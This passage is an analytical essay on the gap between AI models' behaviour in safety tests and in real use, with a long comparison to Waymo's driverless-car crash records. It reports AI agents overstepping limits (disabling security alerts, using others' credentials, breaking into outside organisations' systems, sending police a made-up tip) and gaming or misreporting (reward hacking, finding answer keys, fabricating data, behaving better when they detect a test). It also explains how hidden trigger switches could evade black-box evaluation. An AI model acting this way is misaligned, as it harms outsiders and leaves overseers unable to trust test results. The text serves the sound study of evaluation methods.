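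### Fixed tests, monitoring and auditing at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains how the company combines fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing. The fixed tests usually begin with a failure already observed. OpenAI turns it into a set of tasks with defined criteria and runs the same tasks on later models. Recent tests check, for instance, whether an agent attacks infrastructure outside its assigned task or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents.

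These tests are good for checking whether a known problem has come back. OpenAI designs the tasks to provoke misbehaviour rather than sampling them at random from real use, so a 5% failure rate doesn't mean that 5% of customers will see a failure.

The number of tasks matters too. Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios for reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% of the time. The difference between the two models is clear, but even if a model had never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the share of other scenarios in which it reliably cheats would be about 11%.

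Monitoring covers what models do during training and in real work. OpenAI tracks warning signs during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue. Monitoring can reveal behaviour that nobody would have thought to test. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of OpenAI's post, describes an agent used inside OpenAI. Its user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include security alerts and disabled them.

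Monitoring can also give a failure rate for real use, which neither of the other methods can. But the rate includes only failures that the monitor recognises, and they are counted only after they have happened.

In adversarial auditing, OpenAI uses AI agents to try to make a model misbehave. HeadTopics reports that the agents have found cases of a model using someone else's credentials to finish a task, removing a check that was blocking its work, and making up replacement data without telling the user. These findings don't show how often this behaviour occurs in real use. They also depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, as РБК-Україна notes in *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on the post.

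The shop could use the three methods in a similar way. An audit might find the crafted request, monitoring would show whether any customer had sent something like it, and a fixed test would check whether the request still works on the next version of the assistant.

OpenAI argues that the three together provide stronger evidence than any one of them alone. This is surely right, but the gain depends on whether they miss the same things. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar hope, that two versions of a program written by separate teams will rarely fail together. Suppose each version fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in a million. But suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each still fails on 1 input in 1,000, but both now fail on

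0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 input in 10,000,

which is a hundred times as often. Experiments with separately written programs had found that the second version helped, though much less than independence would imply.

Safety evaluations could easily have the same weakness. If a situation is so unusual that the people writing the fixed tests never think of it, the auditors may not try it either, and the monitor may miss the resulting failure. In both fixed tests and audits, a model may also detect that it is being tested and act differently, so its failure rate in use could be higher or lower than in the tests, even on the same questions.

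## Experiments that compare behaviour in tests and in use

Suppose a tester and a real customer type the same question about a merged account, but the tester's account is in the name of "Test User" and its last order is number 12345. If the assistant's reply depends on details like these, the vendor can truthfully report that it disclosed no data in tests, yet it may still disclose data in use, even if the vendor asked the right questions in the right proportions. Running more tests from the same account would not reveal the problem.

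Behaviour in tests and in use can also differ without the model noticing that it is being tested. Companies often test support agents on customers played by a language model. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* describes a 2026 Carnegie Mellon University study in which 451 people acted out 165 airline and retail tasks. The researchers compared their conversations with those of 31 simulated customers. When an agent asked for a name and ZIP code, one person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o gave the same details in a cheerful full sentence. The agents scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Cooperative customers are easier to serve, so the agents could have scored higher without recognising a test.

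*A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this kind of gap a mismatch between evaluation and deployment. It is different from evaluation awareness, in which the model recognises the test. A company can reduce a mismatch by making its simulated customers terser and less polite. Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because the next model may notice flaws in the test that the current one missed.

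### How often models recognise a test

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports an experiment in which nine models judged whether 1,000 transcripts came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Unusual formatting and made-up web pages were among the clues. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests, so a model can also misclassify real use as a test.

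In that experiment the researchers asked the models whether they were being tested, but models also raise the question unprompted. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put the share of cases in which this happens at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 behaved on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The questions were so specific that the model guessed they came from a benchmark. It worked out which one, found the answer key and used it, so its score on those questions did not measure ordinary web research.

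A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, an Anthropic method that translates a model's internal states into words found signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that a monitor that reads only a model's output will miss such recognition.

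In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that a buyer cannot learn how recognising a test changes Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour from the percentages in its system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, the model's internal states suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether the affected choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

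### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the effect directly. They define the Evaluation Differential, or ED, of a behaviour as

ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of the behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D is its rate in contexts like real use, for the same tasks. Suppose the shop's assistant discloses data in 0.2% of test conversations about merged accounts and in 1% of real ones. Its ED is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 percentage points. For a harmful behaviour, a negative ED means that the tests make the system look safer than it is.

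The scoring rule has to be the same in both contexts. If the vendor's testers count a partly hidden address as a disclosure and the shop's staff don't, the ED will partly measure their disagreement. The simulated customers could also produce an ED, because the definition doesn't require the model to recognise the test.

To compare different behaviours, Vishwarupe and colleagues also divide the ED by the standard deviation of the scores. This can make rare harms look less serious than they are. For the shop's assistant, the result is about −0.1, half the size of what statisticians usually call a small effect (about 0.2), yet real customers see five times as many leaks as the tests predict. The paper sensibly recommends reporting the plain difference too.

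An evaluator who mixes the two contexts and reports only the average cannot recover the ED. The proof needs just two imaginary models. The first always shows the behaviour in test-like contexts and never in contexts like real use. The second shows it half the time in both. If the evaluator takes half the cases from each context, the first model averages

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½,

and the second also averages ½. But the first has an ED of 1 and the second an ED of 0. More runs would only confirm that the averages are equal.

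Reporting the two halves separately would solve this problem. A score from tests alone is worse, because it gives P_T but does not constrain P_D at all.

### Which claims survive a gap

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims into four classes by how a gap between behaviour in tests and in use affects them. The examples here use the shop's assistant, whose rates are 0.2% in tests and 1% in use.

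| Class | Example of a claim | What the gap does to it |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | "The assistant can disclose a stranger's order" | Nothing: one disclosure in a test is enough to prove it |
| ED-degraded | "It does so in 0.2% of conversations about merged accounts" | The test no longer supports the exact figure for real use |
| ED-inverted | "It does so in at most 0.5% of them" | The tests seem to confirm it, but it is false in use |
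| ED-undetermined | Any of these rates, if nobody can estimate the gap | Nobody can tell yet whether the claim survives |

The first class also includes some upper limits. If there is good reason to think the test provokes the behaviour more than real use does, the rate in the test is an upper limit on the rate in use. A degraded claim still has some value, because knowing the direction of the gap gives a limit on one side.

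The paper's own example of an inverted claim concerns scheming, in which a model pursues an aim while hiding it from the people in charge. A test finds scheming in 5% of cases, and the developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. Suppose other evidence indicates an ED of −20 points, because the model schemes less when it recognises a test. Then

P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%,

which is well above the limit. In general, a claim that the rate in use is at most τ fails whenever ED < P_T − τ. Here that means any ED below −5 points.

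The arithmetic is right, but somebody had to measure the −20 points. A developer who has measured the rate in use can compare it directly with the limit and doesn't need the ED. The ED is useful when somebody measures it on one model or set of tasks and applies it to another, which assumes that the gap stays about the same.

Some tests have no counterpart in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention tasks that exist only as tests, such as scenarios that a red team writes for a single model. Many of the most serious safety claims rest on scenarios like these. If a test gives a model an opportunity to sabotage the laboratory that runs it, there may be no ordinary work to compare it with, and real cases would be too dangerous to collect.

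### What testing from the outside can miss

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that even extensive testing may not expose a difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. "Black-box" means that the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The proof concerns a model with a hidden internal switch that certain inputs, called triggers, turn on. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test inputs but at least a larger share δ of the inputs in use. The model's outputs are the same as a safe model's while the switch is off and completely different while it is on. The evaluator draws m test inputs at random and has no data from real use.

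Under these assumptions, the evaluator's estimate of the failure rate in use will be wrong, on average and in the worst case, by at least

(δL / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

L is how much worse the results are on triggers than on other inputs. It is 0 if there is no difference, and 1 if failure is certain on triggers and success is certain on other inputs.

Suppose the switch responds to details found in 20% of real conversations but in only 1 of every 100,000 test conversations, and that the assistant discloses data whenever the switch is on and never otherwise. The vendor runs 10,000 tests. There is a 90% chance that none of them contains a trigger, and the results then look exactly like those of a safe assistant. The true failure rate in use is 20% for this assistant and 0% for the safe one. If the vendor estimates 10%, it is wrong by 10 points in both cases, and any other estimate is worse in one of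 them. The formula is more cautious than this reasoning and gives

0.2/4 × 0.90 = 0.045,

or 4.5 points. To have a 95% chance of meeting even one trigger, the vendor would need about 300,000 tests, as the rule of three also implies.

A switch that depends on whether a conversation looks real is an extreme case. ε is then close to 0 however many tests the vendor runs, and δ is close to 1, so the error is at least 25 points. "Harmless when tested" plays much the same role here as "harmless until January" did in Goodman's riddle, except that the model can check which condition applies.

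The result shows what is possible, but no one has shown that a real model contains a switch this clean. It is also much weaker when testers can choose each question based on earlier replies. For these testers, Srivastava proves a second limit, (εL/4)(1 − mε), which for the same figures is about 2 in a million, an error too small to matter to a shop. The limit is low because this proof places the triggers at random, and random triggers are on average as rare in use as in tests.

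Srivastava's argument that a model can look safe to any clever tester and still fail often in use relies on a hidden switch for the unsafe behaviour. The conditions of use supply something like a cryptographic key that turns the switch on, and a tester without the key could not find it with any practical amount of computing. An attacker might plant such a switch. It seems much less likely to appear by accident during training, although nobody can rule that out from the outside.

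The proofs also assume that the evaluator knows nothing about behaviour in use. A large developer knows something about it, because it keeps records of what its models do for customers.

### Heeding warnings in tests and in real coding work

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) used records of this kind at OpenAI to study long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test was about respecting warnings, and the matching real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

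All six models did worse in the test than in comparable real work, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. If failure means ignoring a warning, the ED for failure was positive for every model, whereas it was −20 points in the scheming example. The claim that a model ignores warnings no more often in use than in the test would have been true of all six.

Awareness of being tested does not fully explain why the models acted differently in tests. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. But when Hsu and Arnesen told the agent plainly that it was being evaluated, success did not change significantly. Success changed a great deal when they told the agent what the test was for, rising or falling depending on whether they named the right objective or a wrong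 one.

Infobae's figures for what the models had supposed without being told fit this result.

| What the model took the test to measure | Success |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings, which was correct | 61.3% |
| Resisting malicious instructions, which was not | 22.8% |
| All attempts together | 46.1% |

A warning in the middle of a task can look much like an instruction planted by an attacker. An agent that treats the task as a test of whether it ignores planted instructions will presumably ignore the warning and fail. A more suspicious agent could therefore score lower even if it is just as likely to heed a warning it recognises as genuine.

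The wrong guesses probably don't explain the whole gap. If 61.3% of all attempts had succeeded, the overall figure would have been about 15 points higher, which is more than the smallest gap but less than half of the largest. This calculation may overstate the effect of the guesses, because the cases in which a model guessed wrongly may have been harder in other ways. The intervention avoids that problem, but it changed only the test cases. It therefore shows that a supposed objective can change a score, but not how much of the difference between tests and real use it explains. According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen also matched test cases with real ones only approximately. Their sample was small, with six models from one developer.

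OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. The test therefore gave some support to the claim that one model heeds warnings more often than another, although it gave the wrong rate for both.

### Telling a model that it is in a test

A week after OpenAI's study, a small experiment on Anthropic's models suggested the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 behaved in a honeypot, an environment that contains a tempting chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start of the prompt, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without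 it and 53% with it.

The post describes itself as very tentative, reasonably, since the work took a couple of days, used one honeypot because such runs are expensive, and tested the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier work. A different honeypot might give a smaller effect. But the choice of wording seems unlikely to explain a drop from 34% to 7%, especially since Fable 5.1 was tested with the same honeypot and the same line.

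A low cheating rate on honeypots may not carry over to ordinary work. On a set of honeypots that peralice's group was developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did exploit the flaws in the scoring system of an ordinary programming task, and peralice's impression was that outside recognisable honeypots it lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, the claim that Fable 5.2 cheats a third as often as Opus 5.5 is false for the work that customers give it.

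The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Hsu and Arnesen's plain statement said only that there was a test. The line given to Fable 5.2 also said that the benchmark measured "agent behaviour", from which a model can easily guess that somebody is watching for shortcuts. This line resembles the condition in which OpenAI's researchers named the right objective, and models behaved better under these conditions in both experiments.

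Earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research also directly changed how aware models were of being tested. Hobbhahn reports that covert behaviour, meaning actions a model hides from its user or developer, increased when the researchers removed the model's reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they inserted such reasoning. The researchers had also trained models to scheme less, and this training made the models more aware of tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

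Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Anthropic's Siren test leaves an agent a way out of a sealed environment, with a file of passwords as bait. According to the Russian news report *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), one of the company's researchers said that in other experiments Claude sometimes kept to its limits better when it took a situation to be real.

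Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated freely on graded tasks but, like the normal model, refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to help. An evaluator whose tests looked like graded tasks would have overestimated the danger to ordinary users.

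The direction can even vary within one model. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it supposed that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it supposed that the user was testing its limits. Both count as evaluation awareness, so a percentage that combines them is little help in judging whether the model was more or less willing to comply than usual.

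The failure rate in use can therefore be higher or lower than the rate in tests. A developer who learns that a model recognised 40% of its tests can't assume that the measured failure rate is too low, because for some behaviours it will be too high. If the failure rate in tests is 5% and all we know is that the rate in use might differ by up to 20 percentage points in either direction, the rate in use could be anywhere from 0% to 25%.

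### Fink, mask or narrower trigger

A fink removes a disposition when its trigger occurs. Evaluation awareness looked earlier like a possible example, but the description fits a single conversation better than it fits the model. Once the assistant has read the name "Test User", the rest of that conversation may carry no risk of disclosure. But the test doesn't change the numbers that training fixed inside the model. Another copy of the assistant may be talking to a real customer at the same moment, and it is as likely to disclose data as before, so the vendor's product still has the disposition.

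A mask leaves the disposition in place and blocks its display. This fits a model that would take a shortcut but holds back because it has inferred that someone is watching. The OpenAI and Apollo result can also be described this way, since covert behaviour returned when the researchers removed the model's awareness of being tested. A test would also mask an ability if a model performed badly on purpose to improve its chances of release or reduce its monitoring. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers this possibility.

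Masks explain the OpenAI study less well, because the behaviour missing from the test was good. If the test masked a disposition to heed warnings, then we need one mask for good behaviour and another for bad, and we can't tell in advance which one a new test will activate.

The remaining possibility is that the disposition has a narrower trigger than the tester assumed. Perhaps the assistant is disposed to disclose data when someone *it takes for a customer* asks about a merged account. A question from Test User would then lack that trigger, and the vendor would have tested a different case without realising it. Vishwarupe and colleagues take a similar view when they call evaluation contexts "behavioural inputs". A test context can also set off bad behaviour that ordinary use does not. Hacker Opus is the clearest example, because a visible grader helped set off the bad behaviour and ordinary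 requests lacked one.

A trigger can always be narrowed afterwards to fit whatever happened, and "unless something interferes" has the same problem. A narrower trigger is therefore worth accepting only if it predicts something new. If the supposed objective helps determine whether an agent heeds a warning, naming a different objective should change how often the agent does so. Hsu and Arnesen found that it did. They also found that a test alone was not the trigger for those agents.

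A narrower trigger is the best general description on present evidence, though some cases may still be masks. Fable 5.2's drop from 34% to 7% fits either explanation. Researchers might be able to tell them apart by reading the model's reasoning or internal states. If the drop is due to a mask, they should sometimes find the model working towards the shortcut and then dropping it because of the test, whereas a narrower trigger would leave no abandoned attempts to find. A mask hides a tendency that is already active during the test, so a tester with access to the model's internals could count how often it appears. If the test lacks the trigger, the tester could count it only after someone adds the trigger.

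### Evidence that a test result carries over

Showing that a rate measured in a test carries over to use requires separate evidence, and a matched comparison like OpenAI's is the most direct kind. It works best for common behaviour. In the example where the assistant leaks in 0.2% of test conversations about merged accounts and 1% of real ones, the vendor would need about 1,500 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level. The shop has only about a thousand real conversations about merged accounts a year. By the end of the comparison, a dozen or so customers' orders would have leaked and the vendor would probably have released a new version.

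A developer might instead take the gap it found for older models and apply it to a new one. But the gaps for Hsu and Arnesen's six models vary widely. If a seventh model heeded warnings in 50% of test cases, applying those gaps would give estimates from about 60% to 87% for real use. The gap may also change as models improve, because each generation is better at spotting odd tool responses and invented data.

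Replaying real conversations makes a test look more like use. OpenAI's *Deployment simulation* lists models' ability to recognise ordinary tests among the problems the method is meant to address, but replaying doesn't remove this problem entirely. Any tools used in the conversation have to be simulated, and Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that even a replayed conversation is a test. Developers also usually can't show private conversations to outside evaluators. OpenAI has looked at public chat data as a substitute.

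An evaluator without any records can still check whether the model's beliefs about a test affect its behaviour. cheema uses "evaluation invariance" for how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test, and Anthropic asks for such consistency in its written principles for Claude. The vendor could run the same questions about merged accounts in three versions, one with no stated purpose, one described as a test of privacy and one as a test of helpfulness. If the disclosure rate stays near 1% in all three, the assistant's guess about the purpose probably has little effect, though a sentence in a prompt may not affect a model as much as its own guess would. If the rate runs from 0.1% under "privacy" to 3% under "helpfulness", the vendor has no good reason to quote any of the three rates as the one customers will experience. To estimate that rate, it would have to count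 disclosures in real conversations.

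## Records of driverless cars and AI agents in use

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, keeps counts of this kind. It compares its crash rate on "rider-only" trips, which have no human at the wheel, with that of human drivers on surface streets (roads other than motorways). Waymo says its driving system is better than people at avoiding crashes that cause injuries. This claim is about a crash rate within an operating domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work.

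### 220 million miles without a driver

By March 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million rider-only miles, according to the trade newsletter EVwire. The newsletter reports how many fewer crashes the cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The other columns of the table are calculated from those figures. For example, if 45 fewer crashes is a 94% reduction, human drivers would have had about 48 crashes and Waymo's cars had about 3.

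| Type of crash | Fewer crashes | Human drivers (implied) | Waymo (implied) | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 45 (94%) | 48 | 3 | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 306 (82%) | 373 | 67 | 77% to 86% |
| Any injury | 707 (82%) | 862 | 155 | 79% to 85% |

The 94% comes from the newsletter's headline and evidently refers to serious crashes. The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's count but not uncertainty in the human rate, so they are a little too narrow. Even so, chance doesn't plausibly explain any of the three reductions.

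The interval for serious crashes is wide because a count of three could easily have been one or eight. The cars' advantage over human drivers may therefore be no greater for serious crashes than for other injuries. Hawkins (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, after 170.7 million miles, Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 92%, which also works out at about three crashes. So there were probably few or no new ones in the next 50 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 11.

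Deaths are too rare to support a separate claim about them. Americans die on the roads a little over once per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect only two or three deaths in 220 million miles of ordinary driving.

### Which human drivers?

"45 fewer serious crashes" is a counterfactual claim about what would have happened if people had driven those miles, so analysts have to estimate it from other people's trips. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, based its human benchmarks on police-reported crashes and state figures for the distance people drive, and compared eleven types of crash separately. Waymo (2025) takes its human benchmarks from the areas where it operates, since a mile in central San Francisco differs from a mile on a country road. Waymo also revises its data and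 methods from time to time, so figures from different editions may not be strictly comparable.

People often don't report minor crashes to the police, but companies have to report those involving their driverless cars. This makes human drivers look safer than they are. The problem is smaller for crashes that set off an airbag or seriously injure someone, which is a reason to give those comparisons more weight.

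The figures also depend on Waymo's own count of its miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, points out that companies don't have to report how far their cars drive. Waymo does so voluntarily but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates. IIHS also warns that the official databases make it hard to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, according to Hawkins.

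Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The average may be the right benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, if the taxis would replace drivers of all kinds. But a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi with a sober driver needs a comparison with sober taxi drivers.

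Waymo used a stricter standard, a fully attentive human driver, after one of its cars hit a pedestrian. The company said that such a driver "in this same situation" would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 miles per hour, considerably faster than its car did (Education Week, 2026). That comparison seems to start from the car's actual position and speed when the pedestrian appeared, but a careful driver might have approached more slowly and avoided the situation. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating how the cars behave around schools, including whether they keep to speed limits. Its investigation therefore covers how the cars approach such situations, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

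### Driving past school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

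NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo car that passed a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September. Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions caused by the fault. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed its buses during the school year. The district complained that one car passed a bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", according to The Robot Report.

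These failures do not refute the claim about crash rates, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone does not add to the number of crashes. Even if ten people had been injured in ten separate crashes, the implied total would have risen only from 155 to 165, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to about 81%. When Waymo announced the recall, it also said that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). The recall does not contradict that figure. But a parent who wants to know what the car will do at a bus stop can learn almost nothing from an average over 220 million miles.

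The failures happened inside Waymo's operating domain, since school buses use surface streets in the cities it serves. They were also lawlike. The same software produced the same behaviour in Atlanta and Austin, and the recall report estimates that 100% of the affected vehicles had the defect, although most of them presumably never passed a bus illegally. Each car was disposed to do so if it met a bus in the right circumstances. The release was also close to an experiment, because the older feature had been harmless until the predictions changed.

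After changing the software, Waymo in effect made a new conditional claim, that cars with the update would stay stopped for school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its fixes were sufficient and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts. If the faulty calculation caused every failure, removing it should have ended them. But BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district listed at least five violations after Waymo said it had issued a fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating another incident from 12 January, eight weeks after the last car received the update. Either the update didn't fully remove the fault, or the cars also pass buses for some other reason.

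The recall report contains no failure rate for school buses. To calculate one, we would need to know how often the cars encountered a stopped school bus, and the 12 citations cover only the encounters in which a car was cited. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall, but the report doesn't give those figures either. A favourable comparison would have been a weak defence anyway, because the law requires every driver to stop, regardless of how often other drivers do.

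### New cities and new weather

Waymo said on an older version of its website that its system makes roads safer "in the places where we currently operate". Because of the word "currently", the claim extends to each new city as soon as Waymo starts operating there, with no change in wording, even though its cars have hardly driven on those streets. Waymo says its safety performance "remains exceptionally robust" despite the move into airports and new cities, but an overall average is poor evidence for this.

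Suppose a new city accounts for 2% of the miles, and the cars crash there exactly as often as human drivers. Everywhere else their rate is 18% of the human rate. If the human rate is the same in all the cities, the overall figure is

0.98 × 0.18 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.20.

The reported reduction would fall only from 82% to 80%, even though people in the new city had gained nothing.

Separate figures for each city would reveal the problem, but slowly for serious crashes. The table implies that human drivers have one about every 4.6 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its cars do better. The whole fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could cover that distance in three and a half weeks. A city with 2% of those miles would need more than three years. For crashes causing any injury, that city would need only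 about ten weeks without one, because human drivers have them much more often.

The same applies to new software. The 220 million miles were driven using many releases, but tomorrow's passengers will ride with the latest one. The fault in the August 2025 release also took less than three and a half weeks to appear, as the first known incident came within about a week of broad deployment.

Most of the evidence also comes from mild climates. In *Waymo*, Chowdhry (2026) lists Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin among the main places where the cars drove their first 170 million miles, and it seldom snows in these cities. If the cars stayed parked in bad weather while the human benchmark included crashes on icy roads, the comparison would be biased in the cars' favor. If the cars start to drive in snow, we can't infer much about their safety there from the old crash rate unless we know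 why it was low.

Some of the likely reasons hold anywhere, such as the fact that a computer doesn't get drunk. But snow can hide lane markings and cover sensors, and no number of miles on dry roads can show how well the cars cope with that. Software faults also spread from city to city much faster than bad habits spread among human drivers. The August 2025 change gave every car in the driverless fleet the same defect within weeks.

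### When the isolation failed

We know that Waymo's cars were in use on the streets the claim covers. In 2026, several of Anthropic's models caused harm when a condition that was supposed to hold did not. Anthropic measures how well its models can attack computers by giving them a made-up company to break into and a hidden piece of information to find there. It runs these tests without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In their prompts, the models were told that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the tests.

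Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that models entered the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Claude Opus 4.7 entered one company's systems in four runs and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application.

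Six in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 23,500, but that figure doesn't measure how often a model attacks outsiders when isolation fails. Anthropic had selected runs in which it thought a model could have got online. To calculate the rate, we would need to know how many of those runs actually had an open connection and a model with a reason to use it.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems. The first search had missed the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that in October the company disclosed less serious actions on outside systems, including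 some that belonged to government agencies. In one case, a model sent a police department a made-up tip about a homicide. These cases don't contradict the September statement, which covered only cases of similar or greater severity, but they would have surprised a reader who missed that limit.

### Untested or false?

These runs can't be counterexamples to the claim "in an isolated environment, the model will not harm outsiders", because their environments weren't isolated and the antecedent was therefore false. If the claim is read as a material conditional, the runs make it vacuously true. On any more sensible reading, they don't test it.

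Anthropic said in September that it believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is very plausible, because a machine with no outside connection can't reach anyone, whatever the model tries to do. But then the isolation would be what prevented harm, and we could learn nothing about the model from the absence of incidents. In simulated tasks that no model could finish without probing or breaking a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs.

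The meaning of "isolated" also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached another company's systems. This case refutes the corresponding claim about OpenAI's models if "isolated" means that nobody has left a connection open. Defining it to mean that no model could get out makes the claim almost certainly true, but then an engineer can't confirm the condition just by checking the settings.

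However, people relied on a different claim. Anyone who approves such a test needs to believe "if we run the test in this way, no outsider will be harmed". The antecedent is that staff follow the planned procedure, including setting up the isolation. Staff ran the tests and outsiders were harmed, so the claim about the whole arrangement was false. The arrangement was what Cartwright calls a nomological machine, but it lacked shielding.

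Anthropic wrote in July that testing models without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". "Only if" means that containment is necessary for safety. The containment failed, so the tests were not safe.

The two verdicts are about different claims, so they don't contradict each other. Which claim we should hold a company to depends partly on who controls the condition. If a customer gives the shop's assistant more access than the vendor allowed, the vendor can fairly say that its claim didn't cover that. But Anthropic and its partner were responsible for the isolation, so letting them cite its failure as an excuse would protect them from the consequences of their own mistake. The organisations whose systems the models entered had no part in setting the condition, and only the claim about the whole arrangement is useful to them.

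Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. That configuration works like one of Hempel's provisos, and Anthropic now asks testers to verify it before every evaluation.

### Misconfiguration or misalignment?

At first Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up. In its July post, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model in a test). It also told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals" (thezvi takes this quotation from the critic Nathan Calvin). According to thezvi, Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that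 the company could have handled the matter better.

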